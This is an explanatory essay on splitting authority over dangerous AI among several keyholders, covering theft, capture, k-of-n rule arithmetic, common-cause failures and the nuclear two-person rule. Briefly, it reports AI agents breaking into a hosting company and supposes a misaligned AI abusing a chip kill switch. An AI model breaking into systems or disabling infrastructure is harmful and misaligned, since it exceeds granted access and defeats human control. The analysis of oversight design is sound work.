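# Requiring several parties to authorize dangerous AI: two-person rules, threshold keys and divided authority

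## Why central control of AI invites a single failure, and what splitting it means

Multi-party authorization allows a sensitive act to go ahead only when several people or bodies agree to it. Banks use it to protect vaults, armed forces to control nuclear weapons, and custodians of digital money to approve large transfers. In AI policy the idea is newer and remains mostly a proposal. It addresses a problem that arises once a government or company decides that some AI capabilities are too dangerous for general use. Someone must then hold those capabilities, or the right to permit them, and that holder may prove careless, corrupt or wrong.

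### What a central control regime controls

In a central control regime, one authority decides who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. The authority could be a ministry, an international body or a company.

A developer's most direct control is over a model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can monitor how customers use the model and apply safeguards. Anyone who has downloaded published weights can run the model on private hardware and remove the safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The developer therefore loses control over the weights once anyone outside has a copy.

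Large computing clusters offer an earlier point of control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this hardware is the easiest of AI's inputs to govern. Regulators can detect and measure it, sellers can withhold it, and very few firms make it, whereas data and algorithms are too easy to copy to be controlled as well. The hardware is also concentrated in few places. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China.

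Finally, an authority can control decisions about whether a developer may begin a training run and whether it may release the finished model. A decision to publish weights deserves particular care because no one can recall them and they spare the recipient the enormous amount of computation that training requires.

There is a reasonable case for central control. Sastry and colleagues note that if every additional developer of the most advanced models brings large upfront safety and security risks, consolidating development in one institution may be the more efficient way to keep it safe. They do not commit to this argument, and they also offer the counterargument that several developers making separate bets on safety may innovate faster and share some of what they learn.

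### Theft, capture and abuse

Theft can defeat central control even if no one in authority does wrong. Whoever copies the weights, leaving the original in place, can run the model on far less hardware than its training required. Few cases are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, which covers letters that the American congressman Ro Khanna sent to five AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though this is only his opinion.

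Centralization does not clearly make theft more likely. Ten developers with ten similar models present ten targets, while a single institution can spend more on guarding a single store. But the consequences of a break-in grow with what the store contains.

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's capabilities without a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and never touches the stronger model's weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation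 limits what any division of control can achieve, because a rule about who may unlock the weights does not restrict a customer who only asks the model questions.

Capture is control of an authority by the interests it should check. A company facing one regulator has only one office to persuade, staff with its former employees, or threaten with the loss of an industry. The American framework for testing advanced models before release shows conditions in which capture could grow. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the large companies had read it anyway, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. This does not prove capture, since a government may have good reasons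 to consult the firms whose models it tests and to keep some test methods secret. But outsiders cannot judge whom the rules favour without being able to read them.

A central authority can abuse its powers for its own purposes without any outside influence, such as by watching opponents or denying them tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems used in surveillance and military targeting, associates centralization with fewer institutions able to veto or constrain a system. One of its examples is Sfera, a Russian facial recognition system that is exempt from legal oversight of biometric systems. The study also describes a drawback of decentralization. The licence-plate readers of the American company Flock Safety are a scattered network, which is harder to dismantle because it has no central decision-maker.

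Dispersal alone, then, does not solve the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither concentrated nor diffused access is "automatically safe", and that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentration must explain why the available correction mechanisms would fail. That demand is fair, and it raises the practical question of what correction mechanisms a central control regime has when its only authority has failed.

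### The warning about computing power, and the controls of 2026

Sastry and colleagues favour governing AI through computing power, so their warning against concentrating control over it carries some weight. Part of the warning is technical. A kill switch, a mechanism for disabling chips remotely, also creates a new way to attack them. Malicious actors, or a misaligned AI system acting on its own, could use the switch to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering lives. Records of who computes what would also attract intruders.

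The political part concerns the people in charge. Corporations and other powerful actors may attempt regulatory capture, and the paper cites historical work linking centralized power to entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent, poor judgement among rulers and poor economic decisions. That evidence is about states in general, so how far it applies to a narrow licensing office for AI chips is debatable. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) reaches a similar position from constitutional theory. It supports central oversight bodies with real powers but warns that over-centralization creates "brittle single points of failure", and it takes the separation of powers as its model.

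At the end of 2026, the United States, which has most of the hardware, has parts of such a regime. Export control comes closest to the definition. The Commerce Department can block or allow sales of advanced chips abroad without any input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to write stricter chip controls into the year-end defense bill.

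Legal control over the models themselves is weaker. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Control in practice has arguably been firmer. A commentary from China, Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), describes how OpenAI at first opened GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had submitted to the government, and how Anthropic's Mythos 5 was suddenly halted and then returned only for certain cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. However, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's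 *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported in August that a class of cheaper models would fall outside it.

Stronger powers remain proposals, and several would rest on one office:

- A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, as James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported.
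- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a department to license advanced AI development, and its secretary would have exclusive authority over the threshold at which a permit becomes necessary, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

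The shutdown bill would create something close to the kill switch described in the 2024 warning. The switch's safety would depend on nobody stealing, capturing or abusing one department's power to use it.

### Joint authorization, separation of duties and audit

People use "checks and balances" for several arrangements that protect against different things. One is joint authorization, in which several parties must consent to the same act. For example, a release would go ahead only if the developer, an outside auditor and a regulator all approved it. Each is a keyholder, a person or body whose consent counts toward an authorization, whether or not they hold a physical or digital key.

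Separation of duties assigns each step of a process to a different party. One team trains the model, another tests it, and a third uploads it to the servers customers use. This makes fraud harder because no team can complete the process alone. But each team judges only its own step. The third team may upload the model perfectly and still release a dangerous one, because nobody asked it whether the release was wise.

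An after-the-fact audit lets an act go ahead without anyone's consent, and an auditor later examines the records and reports what went wrong. Audits are cheap and do not slow anything down, and the prospect of discovery deters many people. They suit errors that someone can reverse or pay for. Sastry and colleagues argue that control in advance is justified where the harm would be so large that no actor could compensate for it afterwards, and they advise governments to reserve compute controls for such risks. A leak of dangerous weights would seem to be such a risk, because even the best audit could only establish who had leaked them.

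The three arrangements can work together, and a well-run institution would probably want all of them. Joint authorization addresses the problem of a single authority most directly, because under it no party, not even the highest, can act alone.

### The k-of-n rule and its two errors

A bank might give one key to each of three officers and fit the vault with a lock that opens with any two of the keys. A dishonest officer cannot open the vault alone, and if one officer is ill, the other two can still open it. This is a 2-of-3 rule. In general, a k-of-n rule lets an action go ahead when at least k of n keyholders consent. If the lock required all three keys, k would equal n and every officer would have a veto.

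A rule that requires k of n keyholders to consent can fail in two ways. A wrongful authorization allows an action that should have been stopped, as when two officers open the vault for a thief. It requires k keyholders to consent when they should refuse. The rule can also wrongfully block an action that should have gone ahead, as when a customer needs her money and two officers are away. A wrongful block happens when at least n − k + 1 keyholders are absent or unwilling, because fewer than k are then left to consent.

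| Rule | Wrong consents needed for a wrongful authorization | Absences or wrong refusals needed for a wrongful block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |

The number of keyholders needed to authorize an action and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of keyholders. If n is fixed, requiring one more keyholder for a wrongful authorization therefore means that one fewer is needed for a wrongful block.

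Both errors have occurred around AI under simpler controls. Between October 2024 and May 2025, a smuggling network used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, a case that Gomes takes from the US Department of Justice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, their safeguards mistook its analysis for an attack and wrongly blocked it, CBS News reported, and the company turned to open-weight models. The episode shows that wrongful blocks can also lead people with urgent, legitimate work to look for a route outside the controls.

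Legislators also have to choose between these errors when they decide what happens if a keyholder doesn't respond. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would generally require a developer to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would protect developers from delays at an overworked agency, but it would also allow an unexamined model to be deployed.

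This difficulty is more acute with vetoes. Sastry and colleagues discuss a shared "start switch" for large training runs and observe that a veto makes it harder for a lone actor to impose huge risks on everyone else, but also gives enormous power to each party that can block technical progress. A captured regulator with a veto could protect established companies by refusing every newcomer.

In the table, adding keyholders avoids the trade-off, since moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 raises both numbers. But these figures apply when keyholders fail independently, and often they do not. A common cause is one event or weakness that makes several keyholders fail together. Two bank officers may obey the same forged instruction from head office, or catch the same flu. A second export office that relied on the smugglers' falsified papers would probably have passed the shipments too.

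AI can also introduce common causes of failure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in figures from 2025, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that failures in their services could spread across many firms at once. If a developer, an auditor and a regulator all used the same model to examine a proposed release, a flaw in that model could mislead all three, and their three approvals would provide little more protection than one.

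Independence is the degree to which one keyholder's failure leaves the others' chance of failing unchanged. Gomes points out that aviation, nuclear energy and medical devices all rely on it, layering separate safeguards so that no single breakdown ends in catastrophe. A proposal to divide control over AI can easily specify the number of signatures, but it is harder to establish how likely the other keyholders are to fail when theft, capture, error or abuse has defeated one of them.

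## The arithmetic of shared failure

The protection a k-of-n rule gives depends on how often each keyholder fails and how often they fail together. Engineers have studied joint failure for more than forty years, mostly in nuclear reactors and safety-critical software, where duplicate equipment is common and accidents are serious enough to justify the effort. Their formulas also apply to people and institutions, but their measured values apply much less well.

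### Keyholders who fail independently

Suppose that each of n keyholders has the same chance p of failing during a year. Failing here means that someone who should not have the keyholder's consent can get it, whether by theft, bribery or deception. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly j keyholders fail is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j keyholders out of n. A wrongful authorization becomes possible once k or more have failed, so its probability is a sum:

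P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from k to n

Suppose three keyholders operate under a 2-of-3 rule, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Any of three pairs could fail while the remaining keyholder does not, and each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. Summing the three and adding the one-in-a-million chance that all three keyholders fail gives 0.000298, or about 0.03%. A single keyholder would fail once in a century on average, and the 2-of-3 rule about once in 3,400 years.

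Larger groups look even safer. Under a 5-of-9 rule, there are 126 ways to pick the five keyholders who fail, but each requires five unlikely events, and the overall chance of failure is about one in 80 million per year. Few claims about human institutions deserve that much confidence. This figure comes from multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

### Adding a common cause

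The simplest correction uses a beta factor, β, which is the share of a keyholder's chance of failure, p, that comes from causes affecting all keyholders at once. A common cause makes all keyholders fail together with probability βp, and each keyholder fails separately with probability (1 − β)p. The chance of a wrongful authorization is then close to βp plus the sum above with p replaced by (1 − β)p.

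With β at 10%, the common cause has a yearly probability of 0.1%. The 2-of-3 rule now has about a 0.12% chance of failing, four times the earlier figure. The 5-of-9 rule has a 0.1% chance, some 80,000 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of its remaining risk comes from the common cause, which going to 7-of-13 or 50-of-99 would not reduce. Past a fairly small number, extra keyholders add almost no protection against wrongful authorization. To be safer, an institution has to reduce β or p.

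Wrongful blocks follow the same arithmetic with a different threshold. A k-of-n rule blocks a legitimate action when at least n − k + 1 keyholders are unavailable. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, a 2-of-3 rule blocks 0.7% of legitimate actions. A 3-of-3 rule blocks 14%, because any one absence is enough. The table compares the two errors, with p at 1% for failure and 5% for unavailability.

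| Rule | Wrongful authorization, independent | Wrongful authorization, β = 10% | Wrongful block, independent | Wrongful block, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14% | 13% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 0.003% | 0.5% |

A common cause of absence slightly reduces how often the 3-of-3 rule blocks an authorization, because a single absence is enough to block it and absences that coincide affect fewer occasions than absences that are spread out. Under every other rule in the table, shared absences make blocks more frequent. The β for absences need not equal the β for compromise, since a network outage may cut off all nine keyholders without making any of them easier to bribe.

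Unanimity looks poor in this comparison. With a realistic common cause of failure, 3-of-3 is hardly safer than 3-of-5 against wrongful authorization, and it blocks authorization more than twenty times as often.

### Dependence between people

Most keyholders are people or organizations run by people, and the usual method for estimating how one person's error affects the next comes from nuclear engineering. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) describes this method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst first estimates N, the chance that a person would fail at a task taken alone. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on how closely the task is tied to an earlier one that has gone wrong, and reads off the new chance of failure.

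| Level of dependence | Chance that the second person fails, given that the first has | With N = 1% | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Each formula assumes that the second person either repeats the first one's failure or fails at the ordinary rate. The repetition happens one time in twenty at low dependence and half the time at high dependence. At every level above zero, the second person's chance of failing once the first has failed therefore has a minimum that skill cannot lower. A second officer who makes only one error in a thousand when working alone will still miss about 5% of the first officer's errors at low dependence and about 50% at high dependence. Under high dependence, a second signature therefore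 only halves the risk of a wrongful authorization. A beta factor of 10% gives the second of two keyholders about an 11% chance of failing once the first has failed, which falls between THERP's low and moderate levels.

Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for the values of one-twentieth, one-seventh and one-half. They recommended that others revise them as data came in, but analysts have kept using the equations unchanged. THERP also has no level for negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, a keyholder who learns that a colleague has fallen for a forgery may become more careful. The table is therefore best read as a guide to how steeply protection falls as people become more closely linked. Experiments on human double-checking are a better source for the actual rates.

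### What reactors have measured

There are real data on shared failure in machines. American nuclear plants keep duplicate pumps, valves and generators so that one can take over from another. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have collected records of duplicates failing together that go back to 1980. They call it a common-cause failure when two or more components fail within a short period because of a shared cause.

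The analysts mostly use a refinement of the beta factor called the alpha factor, αₖ, which is the share of all failure events in which exactly k components of a group failed together. If one component failed in n₁ events, two failed in n₂, and so on up to the group's size m, then αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ). Alpha factors can represent a shared cause that disables two pumps out of four, whereas the beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables all the components or none.

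*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives general values for 1997 to 2015. In a group of two components, about 2% of failure events disabled both. In a group of three, about 0.5% disabled all three, and in a group of four, 0.25% disabled all four. The values for 1991 to 2005 were roughly twice as high.

These figures give a beta factor for pairs. Of 1,000 failure events, about 980 disable one component and 20 disable both, which makes 1,020 component failures, 40 of them shared. That is a β of about 4%, so the 10% used above is pessimistic by the standard of reactor hardware. In real groups, shared causes often leave some components working, which the beta factor ignores. This matters for the choice of n because the chance of losing every component falls as the group grows, though slowly. Going from two components to four cuts the share of failure events that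 disable the whole group by a factor of eight. If failures were independent, with p at 1%, the factor would be about 20,000.

How often failures are shared depends heavily on the kind of component and the cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that baseline alpha factors for pumps and generators were 40 to 70% below the general values. Those for strainers, which filter debris from the plant's water, were two to three times higher, presumably because duplicate strainers face the same dirty water. Failures from environmental causes were two to three times more likely than average to be shared, and failures from design errors were 40 to 80% more likely. Keyholders who all rely on one intelligence report, or one laboratory's test of a model, are probably more like strainers than pumps because they share the same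 input.

The same records show that people can change β. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about 3. The analysts now have so few events that they expect estimation to become steadily harder. Even an industry with decades of records on nearly identical machines has this difficulty. A body that sets up five keyholders for AI will have no measured β and will have to justify an estimate from the design of its system.

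### Why separate work does not ensure independence

People often try to keep keyholders independent by having each examine a request without consulting the others. Software engineers tried a strict form of this, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The engineers hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes.

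Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why this hope usually fails. Imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose programs would give a wrong answer on that input. A program picked at random fails with an average probability p, the mean of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because neither programmer influenced the other. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is therefore the mean of θ(x)², which works out as:

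P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

Suppose an input's difficulty is the probability that a program written for the task fails on it, and p is the average difficulty across inputs. The probability that two programs written in isolation both fail on a random input is then p² plus the variance in difficulty. If their failures were independent, it would be p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens, so programs written in isolation will still tend to fail together.

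Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the mechanism with coins. Two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other. In a more realistic example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed programs that fail twice in 10,000 runs on average, with some inputs harder than others. To bring the failure rate below one in a billion, a majority vote needed seventeen programs, compared with five if the programs had failed independently.

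The same analysis shows a weakness of majority rules. If more than half of the population gets an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose that one request in 60 is a skilful forgery that fools any given keyholder 60% of the time, and that the other requests fool nobody. Each keyholder then wrongly approves 1% of requests, which looks harmless. A 2-of-3 rule lets a forgery through on 1.08% of requests, and a 5-of-9 rule on 1.22%, so both do worse than one keyholder alone. Requiring unanimity still helps, since a 3-of-3 rule lowers the figure to 0.36%, though it also causes more wrongful blocks.

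### The 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had a theory but little data on how uneven difficulty is in practice. Knight and Leveson supplied some a year later in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped make less ambiguous, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further test cases and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program, which had already survived several million tests.

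Six versions never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and on two of those cases eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

The faults behind the joint failures were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the 180-degree case. Neither mistake came from the specification or from copying. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, the common faults involved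 versions from both universities, so distance did not prevent them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

### The dispute over the experiment

The result annoyed some of the people who had developed N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that the students had worked alone without a prescribed method, and that there had been too little testing. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults, and pointed to their own study, in which six programs yielded 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair.

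About five years after their first results, Knight and Leveson gave their side of the dispute in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. That seems right, and it applies to institutions too, where an auditor and a regulator may approve the same bad request for unrelated reasons. They also noted that the Los Angeles specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and variables in detail. This detail was necessary partly because a voter would compare the programs' intermediate results, so the programs had to calculate them in the same order. The need to compare results had made the programs more alike. Something similar happens to keyholders who must all fill in the same form, applying the same criteria to the same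 evidence.

Later evidence favoured Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. Dave Eckhardt and colleagues reported a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The experiment used a method close to the one the critics recommended and, according to the reply, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

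The critics had a better case when they argued that redundancy is worth having. In Knight and Leveson's own data, single versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000 runs, while groups of three with a majority vote failed 0.4 times in 10,000. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, though it would have cut them by a factor of several hundred if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the rate from 60 to 2 in 10,000, a factor of 30, and independent failures would have only about doubled that factor. Shared failures thus reduced the benefit of voting much more in one experiment than in the other, even though the two were fairly similar, so it is unwise to apply either figure to a different task.

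Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability life-critical systems require, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. The one-in-80-million figure for a 5-of-9 rule also assumes independence, and nobody could observe such a system for long enough to confirm the figure.

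Interest in the method has revived lately because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. This removes the old objection about cost, but hard inputs remain a problem, and versions that all come from one model might well share more misunderstandings than the 27 students' versions did.

### Choosing between the two errors

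How many approvals a rule should require is a separate question, which the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz took up in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared two ways of organizing people who screen projects, which they called hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two evaluators approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to another, and approval from either is enough. These are 2-of-2 and 1-of-2 rules. If each evaluator approves a project of a given quality with probability a, the hierarchy approves it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − a)², or a(2 − a).

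If two evaluators each independently approve a project with probability a, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability a². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 2a − a². Unless a is 0 or 1, a² is smaller, so the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. For example, if each evaluator approves 90% of safe requests and 10% of dangerous ones, the hierarchy authorizes 1% of the dangerous requests and blocks 19% of the safe ones. The polyarchy authorizes 19% of the dangerous requests and blocks 1% of the safe ones.

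Whether the polyarchy or the hierarchy is better depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. Moving from the polyarchy to the hierarchy prevents 1.8 wrongful authorizations on average and adds about 178 wrongful blocks, or 99 for each wrongful authorization prevented. Joint approval is then better only if one wrongful authorization does more harm than 99 wrongful blocks. Most people would accept that ratio for publishing weights that could help someone build a weapon, but it would be hard to defend for a researcher's routine access to a model, so applying one rule to both would be a mistake in at least one case.

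Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to committees in which k of n members must approve. The best k rises as bad proposals become more common, or as the harm they do grows relative to the benefit of good ones. However, their model assumes that members judge independently. Any shared cause of error weakens the case for a high k, because additional approvals then prevent fewer wrongful authorizations while still blocking good proposals.

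### When someone is trying to break the rule

All these formulas treat failure as a chance event, like a pump wearing out, but a thief who wants model weights will study the keyholders and choose which ones to target.

An attacker who needs several keyholders must add up the costs of subverting them, whereas small probabilities of failure multiply. Suppose that five keyholders would cost $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $8 million and $10 million to subvert. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs only the cheapest three, for $4 million. Spending more to guard the other two would not raise that total. Raising k, the number of keyholders required, to four would raise it to $12 million. But if all five use the same signing software and finding a flaw in it costs $500,000, the attacker can defeat the whole system for $500,000 at any value of k. The cost of an attack is therefore either the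 sum for the k cheapest keyholders or the cost of exploiting a weakness they share, whichever is lower. Thieves have emptied shared cryptocurrency wallets in both ways.

A beta factor taken from accident records will therefore understate the danger. A β of 10% means that 10% of failures were shared when no one was trying to cause shared failures, whereas an attacker looks for the shared cause first. Attackers also make hard cases more common. In the forgery example, keyholders were fooled on 1% of requests because only one request in 60 was a forgery, but every request from an attacker would be one. Each attempt would succeed about 65% of the time against the 2-of-3 rule, 73% against the 5-of-9 rule, and 22% against 3-of-3.

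The yearly figures assume that no keyholder is already compromised when the year begins, but a thief who copies one key unnoticed can keep it while trying to steal another. If no one detects or repairs any compromise for ten years, each keyholder's chance of having failed grows from 1% to about 9.6%, and the 2-of-3 rule's chance of failure reaches 2.6%. Replacing all the keys every year would make stolen ones useless and keep the rule's ten-year chance of failure to about 0.3%, provided that the failures are independent.

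## The two-person rule in nuclear command

Nuclear forces have relied on joint authorization longer and more heavily than almost any other institution. In the United States, the two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and a launch requires at least two qualified people to act together. The rule is meant to stop a single officer who has become unstable, changed sides or made a mistake. Its best-documented use is on the Minuteman, a land-based missile that the Air Force has kept on alert since the early 1960s.

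### From the order to the launch

To order a launch, the president contacts a command centre, normally the Pentagon's war room, and proves his identity with a code on a card known as the biscuit. The war room turns his chosen war plan into an encrypted message of only about 150 characters, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The message contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and a code that unlocks the missiles. Crews receive it within seconds.

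Two officers staff each underground launch control centre. When an alarm sounds and a launch message arrives, both officers must agree that it is valid. To check it, they open a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The safe holds the Sealed Authenticator, a packet containing a code. If this code matches the one in the message, the officers treat the order as genuine and take out two launch keys.

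They then enter the plan number and the unlock code, which enables the missiles. An officer quoted in Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* compares this step to cocking a pistol. After a countdown, the two officers turn their keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that the key switches at Delta One, a preserved Minuteman launch centre in South Dakota, are 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once. A Minuteman III crew today has to turn a key and three other switches at the same moment.

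When a crew turns its keys, it casts one vote, and the missiles launch after two separate crews have voted. Any two of the five crews in a 50-missile squadron are enough, and an airborne command post can also cast a vote. In the older Minuteman II, the launch sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after it has left the silo.

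Each crew therefore follows a 2-of-2 rule and the squadron follows a 2-of-5 rule, which makes a rogue launch very difficult without giving any one crew a veto. A rogue launch would need four officers in two places. Four officers could also block a launch, but only if each belonged to a different crew. Six officers from only three crews could not, because the other two crews would still have enough votes to launch. If every crew refused, the airborne command post could launch the missiles.

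### Locks on the weapons, and vetting for the crews

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found some of these weapons on allied aircraft with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. Some weapons stationed abroad also needed a key held by the host country. The first permissive action links were mechanical combination locks. Later electronic versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief cannot try every code.

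Missiles have equivalent devices, though submarines got them late. Knight-Boyle reports that American submarine crews were technically able to launch without an outside code until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting the devices to its Trident missiles.

A coded lock makes a launch depend on a code held by someone elsewhere. Four Minuteman officers who conspired to start a war would have their launch keys but not the unlock code. This safeguard requires the code to be secret, and for years the Minuteman's code, reportedly all zeros, was not. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the Pentagon's war room and its backups hold the codes that unlock the weapons. The president does not hold them, and the card he carries, known as the biscuit, only identifies him. Crews who receive a correctly coded order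 assume that it came from the president and cannot confirm it, so their protection against a forged order depends on the people and machines at a few command centres.

The Personnel Reliability Program decides who may work with the weapons. Its monitors check that people with access are mentally, physically and personally fit for the job. The programme's manager at one missile base told Wiese that those who pass are still "susceptible to the same temptations" as everyone else.

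The vetting is meant to remove people who might launch without an order, which lowers each keyholder's chance of failure. It is also meant to remove people who might not turn their keys when ordered, but this makes the remaining keyholders more alike in how they would respond to an order that was wrong.

### Two officers, one message

The two officers in a launch centre can catch each other misreading a message, and neither can launch alone. The keyholders are fairly independent checks on a rogue launch, since several people in different places would have to conspire. They lose that independence when a genuine order from the top should never have been given, because every crew receives the same order and finds that the codes match. Adding crews would then provide almost no extra protection.

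In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and was training as a Minuteman officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Air Force pulled him from training and later moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At a board of inquiry, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

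Accounts differ on what Hering would have done in a launch centre. General Russell Dougherty said Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering said he had always been willing to obey, though with a troubled conscience if nobody would tell him what checks existed on the president.

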